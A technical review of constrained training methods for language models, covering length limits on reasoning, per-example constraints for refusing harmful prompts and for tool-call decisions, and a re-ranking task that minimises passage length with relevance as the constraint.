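| Model and target | Original: accuracy, tokens | Constant multiplier | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
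| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

Adapting the multiplier helped in the first two cases and made practically no difference in the third. The comparison used only one constant weight per target, so a better-chosen constant might have matched the adaptive multiplier in the first two cases.

Every trained model in the table again exceeds its target, by 20% to 66%. The test questions came from mathematics contests and were probably harder than the training questions. During training, DeepSeek-1.5B's average fell to around 2,000 tokens, half its target, and the multiplier declined almost to zero. A model that comfortably meets an average limit on one set of questions can miss it on a different mix. A lower cap in training can't explain the excess this time.

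### A floor on accuracy instead of a limit on length

PALU gives every question its own length cap and cuts off any answer that reaches it. The constrained problem is

minimise L subject to success rate ≥ C

with C set to 0.8. The roles from LACONIC have changed places, so a multiplier would now measure the price of accuracy. Gao and colleagues considered a gradually changing multiplier too slow and too dependent on tuning, and replaced it with a switch. If the model met the floor on a question in the previous pass through the data, its cap falls. Otherwise the cap returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens.

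Each reduction in a question's token cap equals the gap between the length of the model's longest correct answer and a chosen quantile of the correct answers' lengths, which was the median in the main experiment. Suppose a question has a cap of 7,000 tokens and the model answers it eight times. A floor of 0.8 requires at least seven correct answers. If the model meets it, and the longest correct answer has 6,000 tokens and the median one 4,000, the cap falls by 2,000, to 5,000. If only six answers are correct in the next pass, the cap goes back to 16,000.

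PALU reduced DeepSeek-1.5B's average output over five test sets from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, while accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Much of that gain probably came from ordinary reward training, since the model also made 20 training passes over 12,000 mathematics problems. The floor doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy on new questions, or even in training, because a question that the model can't solve keeps the full 16,000 tokens.

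The floor provides a target that needs less adjustment between subjects. In a comparison on mathematics, logic and science questions, methods aimed at 8,000 tokens could not shorten the science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened answers in all three subjects and for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Users still have to choose the quantile, and larger steps shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy slightly. If all correct answers to a question have nearly the same length, even a small cut can make the model fail, so no step works well for PALU.

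*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also relies on a cap, but shares it among several questions. For example, the model gets 5,120 tokens to solve three problems in a row, so a long first answer leaves less room for the others. Tokens within the budget carry no penalty. The paper reports that the model also writes shorter answers when later given one problem at a time, and that the method works better than explicit length penalties.

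### A price that depends on the question

The Adaptive Length Penalty estimates difficulty from the answers that GRPO samples anyway. If p is the share of K answers that are correct, each answer scores

reward − β·(number of tokens)·max(p, 1/K)

With β = 10⁻⁷, a 4,000-token answer loses 0.0004 on a question the model always solves and 0.0001 on one it solves a quarter of the time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies these penalties, which are small beside a reward of 1. When all answers to a question are correct, their scores differ only in the length penalty, so it fully determines the advantages, but when some are wrong, correctness dominates. Much of the adaptation may therefore come from the normalisation rather than from p. If so, a weight of 0.001 should also have shortened LACONIC's answers considerably, but it barely did, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

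In tests with a cap of 4,096 tokens, training DeepScaleR-1.5B this way cut its average response on MATH-500 from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME, average length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The original model's average length on AIME was close to the cap, so the test probably cut off many of its answers and understated its accuracy.

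Xiang and colleagues also compared the hardest 30% of questions with the easiest 30%. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hard questions as on the easy ones, up from 2.41 times for the original model. An average budget is meant to allow this allocation, which LACONIC's clipped cost partly discourages. But β is a penalty coefficient, so it doesn't set a length. Reducing β tenfold raised the MATH-500 average for DeepSeek-1.5B from 679 tokens to 1,063.

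### A barrier instead of a multiplier

Length limits can also apply in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B on a large set of conversations while requiring its average answer length to stay within a stated range. They enforced the range with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the average approaches either limit.

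Let z be the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, so that z is negative when there is room to spare. The basic barrier is −μ·log(−z), where μ is a positive number that shrinks during training. It grows without bound as z approaches zero and has no value beyond it, which is awkward for a model that starts outside the limit. Dhillon and colleagues therefore continue it as a straight line from just inside the limit. Its slope, which acts as the weight on the constraint, is

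μ/max(−z, μ²)

| Position | Weight at μ = 0.1 | Weight at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 inside the limit | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 inside the limit | 2 | 0.2 |
| At the limit or beyond | 10 | 100 |

A multiplier is a running total of past violations, whereas the barrier's weight depends only on μ and the current distance from the limit. The barrier also takes effect before the model reaches the limit. If the constraint needs a weight of 2 to balance the primary objective, the model settles 0.05 inside the limit when μ is 0.1 and 0.005 inside when μ is 0.01. Shrinking μ therefore moves the model closer to the limit from the permitted side.

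The barrier has no dual step size, but the designer must choose how fast μ shrinks. If μ is very small from the start, the weight jumps from near zero to a very large value at the limit, which makes training unstable. Like Safe RLHF, the method estimates z with a moving average over recent batches. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved convergence for a problem like theirs.

Ten models trained with different length ranges all had average lengths within their ranges on held-out conversations, although individual answers could still fall outside them. The average was 121.6 tokens without a constraint, 64.4 with a range of 50 to 75, and 92.7 with a range of 87.5 to 100. The loss on the example answers stayed between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 for the unconstrained model. These limits were easier to meet than LACONIC's because the answers were short and the held-out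 conversations came from the same source as the training data.

Dhillon and colleagues compared barriers with learned multipliers only on limits for helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the same limits, the models trained with multipliers overshot the required scores and had a slightly higher loss, 0.822 to 0.825 compared with 0.814 to 0.820 for barriers. The researchers found the learned multipliers extremely sensitive to their step size, whereas LACONIC's results hardly changed over a tenfold range of step sizes. LACONIC measures length exactly and caps its multiplier, and either could explain the difference.

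## A separate limit for each training example in safety and tool use

When one answer is too long, a shorter answer elsewhere makes up for the cost, so an average limit on length is often good enough. A harmful answer does its damage whatever the other answers contain. Hounie and colleagues therefore give every training example a limit of its own:

minimise the average of f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε for every example x

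Here f(x) is the primary loss on example x, and g(x) is the quantity under the limit.

Suppose g measures how unlikely the model is to refuse a harmful prompt, and the limit is 0.24. Two prompts with values of 0.05 and 0.43 have an average of 0.24, so they satisfy an average constraint. Under a pointwise constraint, the second prompt is 0.19 over its limit. An average constraint also gives both prompts the same multiplier, so training can lower the average by making the model even more likely to refuse the easier first prompt. With separate multipliers, the first prompt soon has little or no weight, and training focuses on the second.

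The experiments compare four formulations:

| Formulation | Requirement | Weight on an example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | One number, chosen in advance |
| Average constraint | The average of g is at most ε | One multiplier for all examples |
| Pointwise constraint | Each g(x) is at most ε | A multiplier for each example |
| Relaxed pointwise constraint | Each g(x) is at most ε + u(x), where u(x) has a cost | A multiplier for each example, held down by that cost |

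Parts of this idea are older. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) also gave each training example its own limit and multiplier, but it had no primary objective, so any model whose loss was low enough on every example was acceptable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) set a safety limit on the answers to every prompt. Late in its training runs, only a few answers per batch were still unsafe, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF's average constraint. Hounie and colleagues list this paper among methods that limit only averages, which makes their approach look newer than it is. Their contribution is to combine an average objective, per-example multipliers and a learned relaxation in supervised fine-tuning.

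Pandit and colleagues reject per-sample limits because enforcing one means controlling the worst answer a model could give to each prompt, which they expect to make training brittle. The safety constraint here is much less demanding because it limits only the probability of one stock refusal per prompt, which the model can compute without generating any answers.

### A squared excess for every example

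Averaging over many inputs shrinks the duality gap, but separate limits get no help from averaging. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, as Amazon's ranker did. Write v for an example's excess, g(x) − ε. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the constraint pushes g down with a weight equal to the multiplier λ. In the augmented version, the weight is

max(0, λ + 2αv)

where the augmentation parameter α sets the size of the quadratic term. With α = 1 and λ = 0.6, an example that is 0.5 over its limit has a weight of 1.6. The weight is 0.6 at the limit, 0.2 when the example is 0.2 below it, and zero when it is 0.3 or more below.

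The three passages from the start show how this fills the dents. With a limit of 300 words and a multiplier of 0.05 per 100 words, the ordinary Lagrangian scores A at 0.80 and both B and C at 0.70, so it selects A, which is too long. Adding a quadratic term with α = 0.04 lowers A to 0.64 and C to about 0.62. B is exactly at the limit, so its score stays at 0.70 and it is selected instead.

*The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that the gap can close even for non-convex and discrete problems if the solver optimises α as well as the multipliers. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove this for constrained learning in *AL-CoLe*, under four assumptions, one of which generalises Slater's condition to non-convex problems. They also warn that the best multipliers may exist only as a limit, which training can approach but never reach.

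α stays fixed in the fine-tuning experiments. Raising α never weakens the bound that the multipliers give, so any value above some minimum is as good as the best one. The minimum depends on the problem, and nobody knows it for a language model.

### One pass through the training loop

Each step of the safety and tool-use runs takes a batch of 32 examples and computes f and g for each. The algorithm first updates the multipliers of these 32 examples:

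λ ← λ + η·max(v, −λ/(2α))

This is the usual rule with dual step size η, except that the second term in the brackets caps how much the multiplier can fall when an example is under its limit. The multiplier therefore can't become negative as long as η is below 2α. The optimiser then takes one step on the model's parameters using the new multipliers. All other multipliers keep their values until their examples come up again, so a run of ten passes through the data updates each multiplier only ten times.

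Setting a separate limit for each example adds very little memory or computing time. Each example's multiplier is a single number, which is tiny next to a text of hundreds of tokens, and it doesn't have to stay in the graphics card's memory. In the re-ranking experiment, a pass took 910 seconds with pointwise constraints and 939 with an average constraint, a difference well within the normal variation.

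The proof of convergence requires the model to get increasingly close to the best response to the current multipliers before each update. One optimiser step per update doesn't ensure this, so the evidence that the algorithm works comes from experiments.

### Letting difficult examples exceed the limit

Some limits may be impossible to meet because an annotator marked a harmless request as harmful, or because two nearly identical prompts have opposite labels. In *Feasible Learning*, mislabelled examples tended to get large multipliers. Because the multiplier of an impossible limit keeps growing, a few bad labels could dominate training.

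The relaxed version lets each example exceed its limit by an amount u, at a cost of β·u². The designer chooses β, and training works out the amounts. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the terms that contain u are

β·u² − λu

The terms in u are smallest at u = λ/(2β), where they equal −λ²/(4β). Substituting this value removes u and leaves a quadratic penalty on the multiplier λ, which discourages very large values.

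If an example's multiplier λ is 4 and β is 10, the example may exceed its limit by 0.2. Halving β to 5 raises this to 0.4. An example with λ = 0.4 may exceed its limit by only 0.02 at β = 10. Most of the relaxation therefore goes to the examples whose limits most restrict the primary objective.

In the augmented Lagrangian, the penalty on the multiplier λ becomes λ²/(4(α + β)), and the quadratic term shrinks as if α were αβ/(α + β). The paper's main text has an extra β in the denominator, both in this penalty and in the formula for updating the multipliers, but the appendix proof gives the version without it, and the algebra supports the proof. The error makes little difference in the safety experiment, where α is 1,000. With β = 10, the correct penalty would shrink a multiplier by only about 0.05% per update. The relaxation there works mostly by reducing the effective α from 1,000 to 9.9.

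There is a simpler way to see what β does. For any given model, the cheapest u that satisfies an example's limit is exactly its excess. The relaxed problem is therefore the same as

minimise the average of f(x) + β·max(0, g(x) − ε)²

So β is a penalty coefficient chosen in advance, but it applies to each example's squared excess rather than to the whole secondary quantity. A designer who uses it no longer states how large the excess may be. The resulting optimisation problem can be solved with the multipliers or by ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss.

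In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) instead use a linear penalty, γ·u. Training then only has to cap each multiplier at γ. With γ = 1, an example with a multiplier of 0.4 gets no relaxation, while one that would need a multiplier of 4 has its limit relaxed until a multiplier of 1 is enough. The relaxation therefore tends to fall on a few examples, which suits a data set with a few wrong labels. In a small test, they fitted a curve to noisy points from a sine wave and required it to pass close to every point. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 let the curve miss a few points, and the result was smoother and generalised better.

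### Refusing harmful prompts

For the safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-7B on the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca's instruction data. The resulting model followed instructions but refused none of the held-out harmful prompts. It was both the starting point and the reference model, and the primary objective was to keep the KL divergence from it small on ordinary instructions.

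One constraint required a stock refusal to be likely on every harmful prompt, and another required it to be unlikely on every harmless one. Both limited the refusal's average log-probability per token. A minimum of −0.24 means a typical token probability of at least e^(−0.24), or 0.79. The maximum for harmless prompts was −2, or 0.14 per token. At these limits, a ten-token refusal has a probability of about 9% on a harmful prompt and two in a billion on a harmless one. The model can also refuse in other words, so a designer can't calculate the refusal rate from the constraint level and has to find a suitable level by trial.

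The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and covered violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. The researchers trained on 12,000 and held out 600. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They measured harmlessness on a separate set of prompts, using the Safe RLHF group's cost model. To measure helpfulness on ordinary instructions, they used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length, so the starting model scores 50% by definition.

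| Training | KL divergence | Helpfulness win rate | Harmful prompts refused | Answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, strongest setting | 2.69 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average, level −0.32 | 0.34 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average, level −0.28 | 0.41 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average, level −0.24 | 0.17 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
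| Pointwise | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 0.10 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 10 | 0.09 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 0.09 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

The pointwise model and the strictest average-constrained model refused nearly every harmful prompt. Their refusal rates differed by 0.2 points, or one prompt in 600. The pointwise model scored 3.8 points higher on helpfulness, its clearest advantage in this table.

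At lower levels of safety, the average constraint is competitive. The model trained with it at −0.32 was almost as helpful as the relaxed model with β = 5 and refused nearly twice as many harmful prompts. At −0.28, its refusal rate was close to that of the relaxed model with β = 20. It was 2.6 points less helpful, but the cost model classified 88% of its answers as harmless, compared with 76.6% of the relaxed model's. Hounie and colleagues acknowledge this and reply, fairly, that such models may be too unsafe to use, but the same objection applies equally to their relaxed models.

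A second table gives stronger evidence for pointwise limits. The share of harmless answers averaged 96 ± 2% for the pointwise model and 78 ± 30% for the model trained with the average constraint at −0.24. If those spreads come from repeated runs, a team that trains with the average constraint can't be confident of getting the good model in the table above.

But the two tables also give different KL divergences for the average-constrained model, 0.17 in the first and 5 ± 1 in the second. The paper attributes that model's lower helpfulness to a much larger divergence from the reference model. That explanation fails if the correct figure is 0.17, because the pointwise model's divergence is 0.15.

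Hounie and colleagues also averaged the constraint violation over the worst 5% of test examples. This average was 0.09 for the pointwise model, 0.31 for the average-constrained model and 0.32 for the fixed-penalty model. The average-constrained model in this comparison had a KL divergence of 0.38, so it was probably the one trained at −0.32, the loosest level in the table. A stricter level might have reduced these violations. The fixed-penalty model used only one weight, 5, so its poor result is weak evidence about fixed penalties in general.

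None of these measurements covers requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The harmless training examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a model could satisfy both constraints by refusing any request containing an alarming word, and its win rate on ordinary instructions would hardly fall. It would have been useful to add XSTest, the benchmark Pandit and colleagues used to show the same problem in a cost model.

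### Deciding when to call a tool

The second experiment concerns the choice an agent makes before using any tool. If a user asks for a flight to Lisbon but gives no date, the agent should ask for one. If it has no flight-booking tool, it should say so. If it has the tool and all the details, it should call the tool. When2Call, a public data set built by Ross and colleagues, also includes a fourth option, answering directly. This option is always wrong in the data set because the model would have to make up the answer.

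The training data has 4,500 examples in which a tool call is the right response, 3,000 that need a follow-up question and 3,000 that no available tool can handle. Hounie and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters each: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and xLAM-2-1b, which was already trained to use tools. The primary objective was again closeness to a reference model.

The constraints set a minimum for the right response's average log-probability per token and a maximum for a wrong response's. The researchers chose −2 and −20 based on accuracy on validation data. A typical token must therefore have a probability of at least 0.14 in the right response and at most two in a billion in the wrong one. No user needs the wrong response to be that improbable, so these limits are tuning parameters, unlike a budget of 300 words, which a user might actually require.

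Many preference-training methods only widen the gap in probability between the right and wrong responses, and they can do this while making both less likely. SimPO, one such method, lowered the probability of both. Pointwise constraints prevent this by setting a minimum probability for the right response, and in training with them, that probability stayed high.

In the test, the model's choice was the one of four candidate responses to which it assigned the highest probability. The scores below are F1 scores. For each option, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's choices of that option that were correct, with recall, the share of cases requiring that option in which the model chose it. CPO is a preference method with a fixed bonus for making the correct response more likely.

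| Model and training | Tool call | Follow-up question | Unable to answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CPO | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama, fixed penalty | 74.3 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Llama, average constraint | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama, pointwise | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama, relaxed | 79.6 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| xLAM, CPO | 82.0 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| xLAM, fixed penalty | 79.5 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 77.6 |
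| xLAM, average constraint | 84.1 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| xLAM, pointwise | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| xLAM, relaxed | 84.0 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 83.8 |

Before this training, the two models answered directly in more than half of the test cases. All the constrained versions did so in 0.6% of cases or fewer.

Nearly all of the pointwise method's lead over the average constraint comes from follow-up questions. On Llama, it scored 17 points higher on these questions but 8 points lower on requests that no tool can handle. On xLAM, it scored 5 points higher on follow-up questions and about the same on the rest. Under the average constraint, large margins on one kind of request may have made up for failures on another. The average constraint's score for follow-up questions on Llama also had a standard deviation of 12 points over three training runs, compared with 0.3 for the pointwise method.

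CPO has the highest average on Llama, so the pointwise method is not the best on every measure. On xLAM, CPO scores lower than both pointwise versions, and its standard deviation is almost 7 points. The researchers tuned every method on Llama and reused the settings for xLAM, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

The average violation among the worst 5% of test examples fell from 18 with an average constraint to 9.4 with pointwise constraints. This is a large improvement, but many new inputs still fall far outside the stated limits. Hounie and colleagues write that the pointwise method also reached a better primary objective in all their tasks. For tool use, however, they report a KL divergence of 7.5 ± 0.5 with pointwise constraints and 7 ± 1 with the average constraint, so the pointwise result is slightly worse, though the difference is within the noise.

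The models never called a tool in this test. A model that correctly decides to book a flight can still enter the wrong date, and multiple-choice questions don't detect that error.

### The settings that matter

Of the four main numbers the designer sets, the constraint level ε and the relaxation cost β determine what the model does. Cutting β from 20 to 5 in the safety experiment lowered the refusal rate from 73% to 21%. Loosening the average constraint from −0.24 to −0.32 lowered the rate from 100% to about 40%.

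Hounie and colleagues varied two solver settings, the augmentation parameter α and the dual step size η, only in their re-ranking task. They measured relevance by a score that equals 1 when the right passage always comes first. As α rose from 1 to 1,000, the score stayed between 0.737 and 0.743, but the passages returned became about 9% longer. With the quadratic term, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 gave scores between 0.724 and 0.743. Without it, the best score was 0.711, at a step size of 1, and the score fell to 0.488 at a step size of 0.001.

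This robustness raises a doubt about how much the per-example multipliers contribute. If a multiplier starts near zero, its value is roughly η times the sum of the example's past excesses, and each example has only about ten of these. The quadratic term contributes 2α times the current excess. With α = 1 and η = 0.001, the past excesses would have to add up to 2,000 times the current one for the multiplier to match the quadratic term. Yet relevance at that step size was at most 0.02 below the best result. The safety experiment used α = 1,000 and η = 1, which gives the same factor of 2,000.

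In these runs, then, most of the enforcement probably came from a fixed quadratic penalty on each example's excess. That would still support limiting examples separately, because neither of the other methods in the comparison, the fixed penalty and the average constraint, did so. It would not show that each example needs an adaptive multiplier. Training again with every multiplier set to zero and the quadratic term kept could settle this.

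The closest comparison in the paper is Cal-DPO, a preference method that adds fixed quadratic penalties for each response. It averaged 77.8 on Llama and 80.8 on xLAM, below the pointwise method's 78.5 and 83.5. But Cal-DPO also has a different primary objective and penalises deviations in both directions, so these differences may explain the gap instead of the multipliers.

### Limits on prompts the model has never seen

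A new prompt has no multiplier, so whether the model stays within the limit depends on how well its behaviour generalises, as with an average constraint.

Hounie and colleagues report two cases in which the effects of pointwise constraints on training data didn't carry over to held-out data. They first trained the safety model on a smaller data set from the Safe RLHF group. The constraints changed the model's probabilities for unsafe responses in the training data but made almost no difference on held-out data. The researchers then switched to BeaverTails for the successful experiment. In another test, on general preference data, pointwise training ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than SimPO did, but the same number of test pairs.

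Boero and colleagues analyse theoretically when such limits generalise. Even their definition of success requires a model to meet the limit only on nearly all new inputs, while coming close to the best possible primary objective. They show that large multipliers make this harder. A large multiplier marks an input that strongly affects the best solution but is unlikely to appear in the training data, and the error bound grows in proportion to the largest multiplier.

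One of their examples has a single parameter θ, which should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of x between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, because x can be arbitrarily close to 0. Training on a sample sets θ to the smallest x in it. If all values are equally likely, 10,000 examples give a θ of about 0.0001. If the chance of an x below t is about e^(−1/t) for small t, 10,000 examples give a θ of around 0.11, and a million examples lower it only to about 0.07. New inputs below θ are rare in both cases, but in the second, θ stays far from the correct answer.

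A rare kind of attack prompt could have the same role in safety training. If the training data has no such prompts, no multiplier can account for them. If it has one, that example may get a very large multiplier, and the model may memorise it. Capping the multipliers improves the bound because training no longer enforces the most demanding limits exactly. That may be right when an example is wrongly labelled, but it is dangerous when the example is a correctly labelled attack, and the size of the multiplier doesn't distinguish the two cases. Before relaxing a limit, a team could have people check the examples with the largest multipliers.

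The safety experiment doesn't test how well the method works when labels are wrong, because Hounie and colleagues kept only prompts rated by more than two annotators who all agreed. This filter removes many of the doubtful cases that the relaxation is meant to handle. The 600 held-out prompts came from the same filtered set and the same three harm categories as the training prompts, so a refusal rate near 100% is little evidence of how the model would respond to the other eleven categories in BeaverTails or to disguised requests.

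The models had between one and seven billion parameters, and every run fitted on a quarter of one graphics card. A larger model can probably satisfy more separate limits at once, because it has more capacity to treat similar prompts differently. It can also memorise more prompts, in which case the training violations would shrink without much benefit for new users. To find out which happens, a team would have to compare the worst 5% of cases in training with the worst 5% on new prompts across model sizes.

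## Shorter passages in re-ranking, with relevance as the constraint

For the three passages at the start of the report, relevance was the objective and length was limited. Hounie and colleagues reverse these roles in the third task they use to test per-example limits. Training minimises the length of the passages a search returns, with relevance as the constraint.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads documents before it answers a question. After a retriever finds candidate passages, a second model, the re-ranker, reorders them so that the language model reads the best ones. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) describes the re-ranker's role as removing noise and promoting passages that are relevant, complete and faithful. This description leaves out length, although long passages take more computation to process and delay the answer.

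### A margin over every irrelevant passage

The re-ranker in this task is a small text encoder that reads the query together with one passage and outputs a score s. Each training query has one relevant passage p and nine irrelevant ones. The constraint is

s(p) − s(n) ≥ ε for every irrelevant passage n of every query

where ε is the required margin. If it holds, the relevant passage comes first.

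The objective works like the LambdaMART cost in Amazon's product search, with brevity in place of purchases. Each passage has a gain, which is the length of the longest candidate minus its own length. The discount for rank r is 1/log₂(1 + r), as in NDCG, but it is zero below the top three. If passage i is shorter than passage j, the pair costs

w · log(1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

where w is the difference between the two gains times the difference between the two discounts. The loss for a query is the sum of these costs divided by the sum of the weights. (The paper also divides each weight by the best attainable total, but this cancels out.)

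Here is one query with three passages and invented numbers:

| Passage | Tokens | Gain | Score before training | Rank | Score after training | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 100 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Long irrelevant | 160 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Short irrelevant | 40 | 120 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Before training, the three pairs contribute as follows:

| Pair | Shorter passage | Weight | log(1 + e^(s_j − s_i)) |
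|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, long irrelevant | Relevant | 22.1 | 0.13 |
| Relevant, short irrelevant | Short irrelevant | 30.0 | 4.02 |
| Long irrelevant, short irrelevant | Short irrelevant | 15.7 | 2.13 |

The loss is 2.31. Minimising it alone would push the short irrelevant passage to the top. With ε = 3, the relevant passage must lead by at least 3 points, but it leads the long irrelevant passage by only 2, which is 1 short of the constraint. After training, the leads are 5 and 3, so both constraints hold, and the loss is 1.03. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from ranking the relevant passage above a shorter one, which the constraint requires.

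The objective therefore affects only which irrelevant passages come next. The paper's example suggests that some of these are more useful than others. For the query "what is sec?", the passages labelled irrelevant include descriptions of the Securities and Exchange Commission's divisions and commissioners, along with a trigonometry cheat sheet. The loss ranks these by length alone, so it would place the cheat sheet above a longer passage about the commission.

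### Results on web-search queries

Hounie and colleagues trained on about 50,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public set of web-search questions, and tested on 5,000 others. They selected queries whose irrelevant passages varied most in length, which leaves more room for savings than an ordinary sample would. They report four measures:

- Hit@3 (also called Acc@3 in the paper) is the share of queries for which the relevant passage is in the top three.
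- MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the relevant passage's rank, so second place counts as 0.5.
- Top-three length is the average number of tokens per passage in the top three.
- LenRank@10 ranks the irrelevant passages among themselves, divides each one's length by its rank and adds up the results. In the invented example, it falls from 160 + 40/2 = 180 to 40 + 160/2 = 120.

Lower is better for the last two measures. The table gives 13 of the paper's 20 configurations. The baseline is monoBERT, a re-ranker trained on the same data for relevance alone.

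| Training | Setting | Hit@3 | MRR@10 | Top-three length | LenRank@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | – | 0.906 | 0.740 | 73.6 | 202.9 |
| Fixed penalty | weight 0.4 | 0.744 | 0.571 | 53.1 | 164.4 |
| Fixed penalty | weight 1 | 0.782 | 0.594 | 62.2 | 182.2 |
| Fixed penalty | weight 10 | 0.813 | 0.619 | 71.5 | 198.4 |
| Average constraint | ε = 75 | 0.731 | 0.591 | 50.2 | 160.2 |
| Average constraint | ε = 90 | 0.805 | 0.638 | 56.5 | 168.4 |
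| Average constraint | ε = 100 | 0.812 | 0.637 | 64.2 | 185.4 |
| Pointwise | ε = 1 | 0.883 | 0.727 | 62.1 | 176.9 |
| Pointwise | ε = 3 | 0.903 | 0.743 | 67.0 | 186.2 |
| Relaxed pointwise | β = 0.3 | 0.748 | 0.616 | 51.0 | 158.4 |
| Relaxed pointwise | β = 0.4 | 0.785 | 0.646 | 53.3 | 161.7 |
| Relaxed pointwise | β = 1 | 0.830 | 0.678 | 56.1 | 166.7 |
| Relaxed pointwise | β = 10 | 0.846 | 0.706 | 58.8 | 171.0 |

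In the fixed-penalty runs, the weight multiplies the relevance term, so a higher weight favours relevance. The relaxed runs use ε = 3, and β is the penalty for exceeding a limit. The dual step size is 0.1 for all three constrained methods, and the pointwise and relaxed versions also have a quadratic term with α = 1.

The pointwise model with ε = 3 ranks relevant passages as well as the relevance-only model. Their MRR@10 differs by 0.003, which is less than the variation of about 0.01 between repeated runs. The pointwise model reduces length by 9%, or about 20 tokens over three passages. With ε = 1, the reduction grows to 16%, or about 35 tokens, but the relevant passage drops out of the top three for another 23 queries in a thousand. These savings might matter to a service with very many requests, but most designers would probably not accept that loss of relevance to save 35 tokens per request.

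The differences between methods are much larger. At about 62 tokens per passage, MRR@10 is 0.727 with pointwise constraints and 0.594 with a fixed penalty, while the average constraint reaches 0.637 at a slightly longer 64 tokens. Below about 50 tokens, pointwise constraints lose most of their advantage over the average constraint. Hounie and colleagues write that the pointwise and relaxed models offer the best trade-offs across the whole range. This is true when length is measured by LenRank@10. When it is measured over the top three passages, however, no pointwise or relaxed model gives results that are both shorter and more relevant than those of the average-constrained models with ε = 50, 60 or 75.

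### Why the average margin works badly

The average-constrained runs needed margins of 50 to 100, while the pointwise runs needed only 1 or 3. Scores have no fixed scale, so training can raise the average margin by stretching the scores of queries that the model already ranks correctly. In the run with ε = 90, the relevant passage seems to have led by about 117 points on average, yet in the worst 5% of cases it trailed by about 119. (This reads the paper's "slack" as the lead with its sign reversed, which fits the pattern across all the runs.)

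The fixed penalty has the same weakness because it also rewards ever larger leads. Even with a weight of 10, which leaves passages almost as long as the baseline's, MRR@10 is 0.619 instead of 0.740. Adding the length loss to monoBERT's ordinary relevance loss would have tested a fixed weight more fairly. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so its results show that an average of raw score differences is a poor measure of relevance, but are weaker evidence about fixed weights in general.

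The pointwise constraint doesn't hold reliably on new queries either. An MRR@10 of 0.743 and a Hit@3 of 0.903 mean that the relevant passage misses first place on at least 35% of the test queries. The relevance-only model has nearly the same scores, so the length objective probably isn't the cause. Hounie and colleagues call correctness non-negotiable, but the constraint only guides training and doesn't guarantee correctness on new queries. This also explains why the size of ε matters. Any positive margin produces the same order on the training data, but a larger one leaves more room for error on new queries.

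### Which quantity gives way

A limit on relevance can select the same passage as a limit on length. Of the three passages from the start, the 300-word limit selects B, which is also the shortest passage with a relevance of at least 0.65.

The choice of constraint matters when a query is harder than expected. Suppose the only candidates are a 500-word passage with relevance 0.90 and a 100-word passage with relevance 0.30. Under a length limit, the system selects the short passage, which may not answer the question. Under a relevance floor, it selects the long one and exceeds the word budget. A designer should therefore constrain the quantity whose failure would do more harm. PALU takes the same approach as Hounie and colleagues for reasoning models, setting a floor on accuracy and minimising length.

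A length limit is also easier to enforce than a relevance floor. A program can count tokens before passing the passages to the language model, so it can enforce the limit on every request. New queries have no relevance labels, so a relevance floor depends on the re-ranker's own estimate. If the language model accepts at most a fixed number of tokens, length has to be the constraint.

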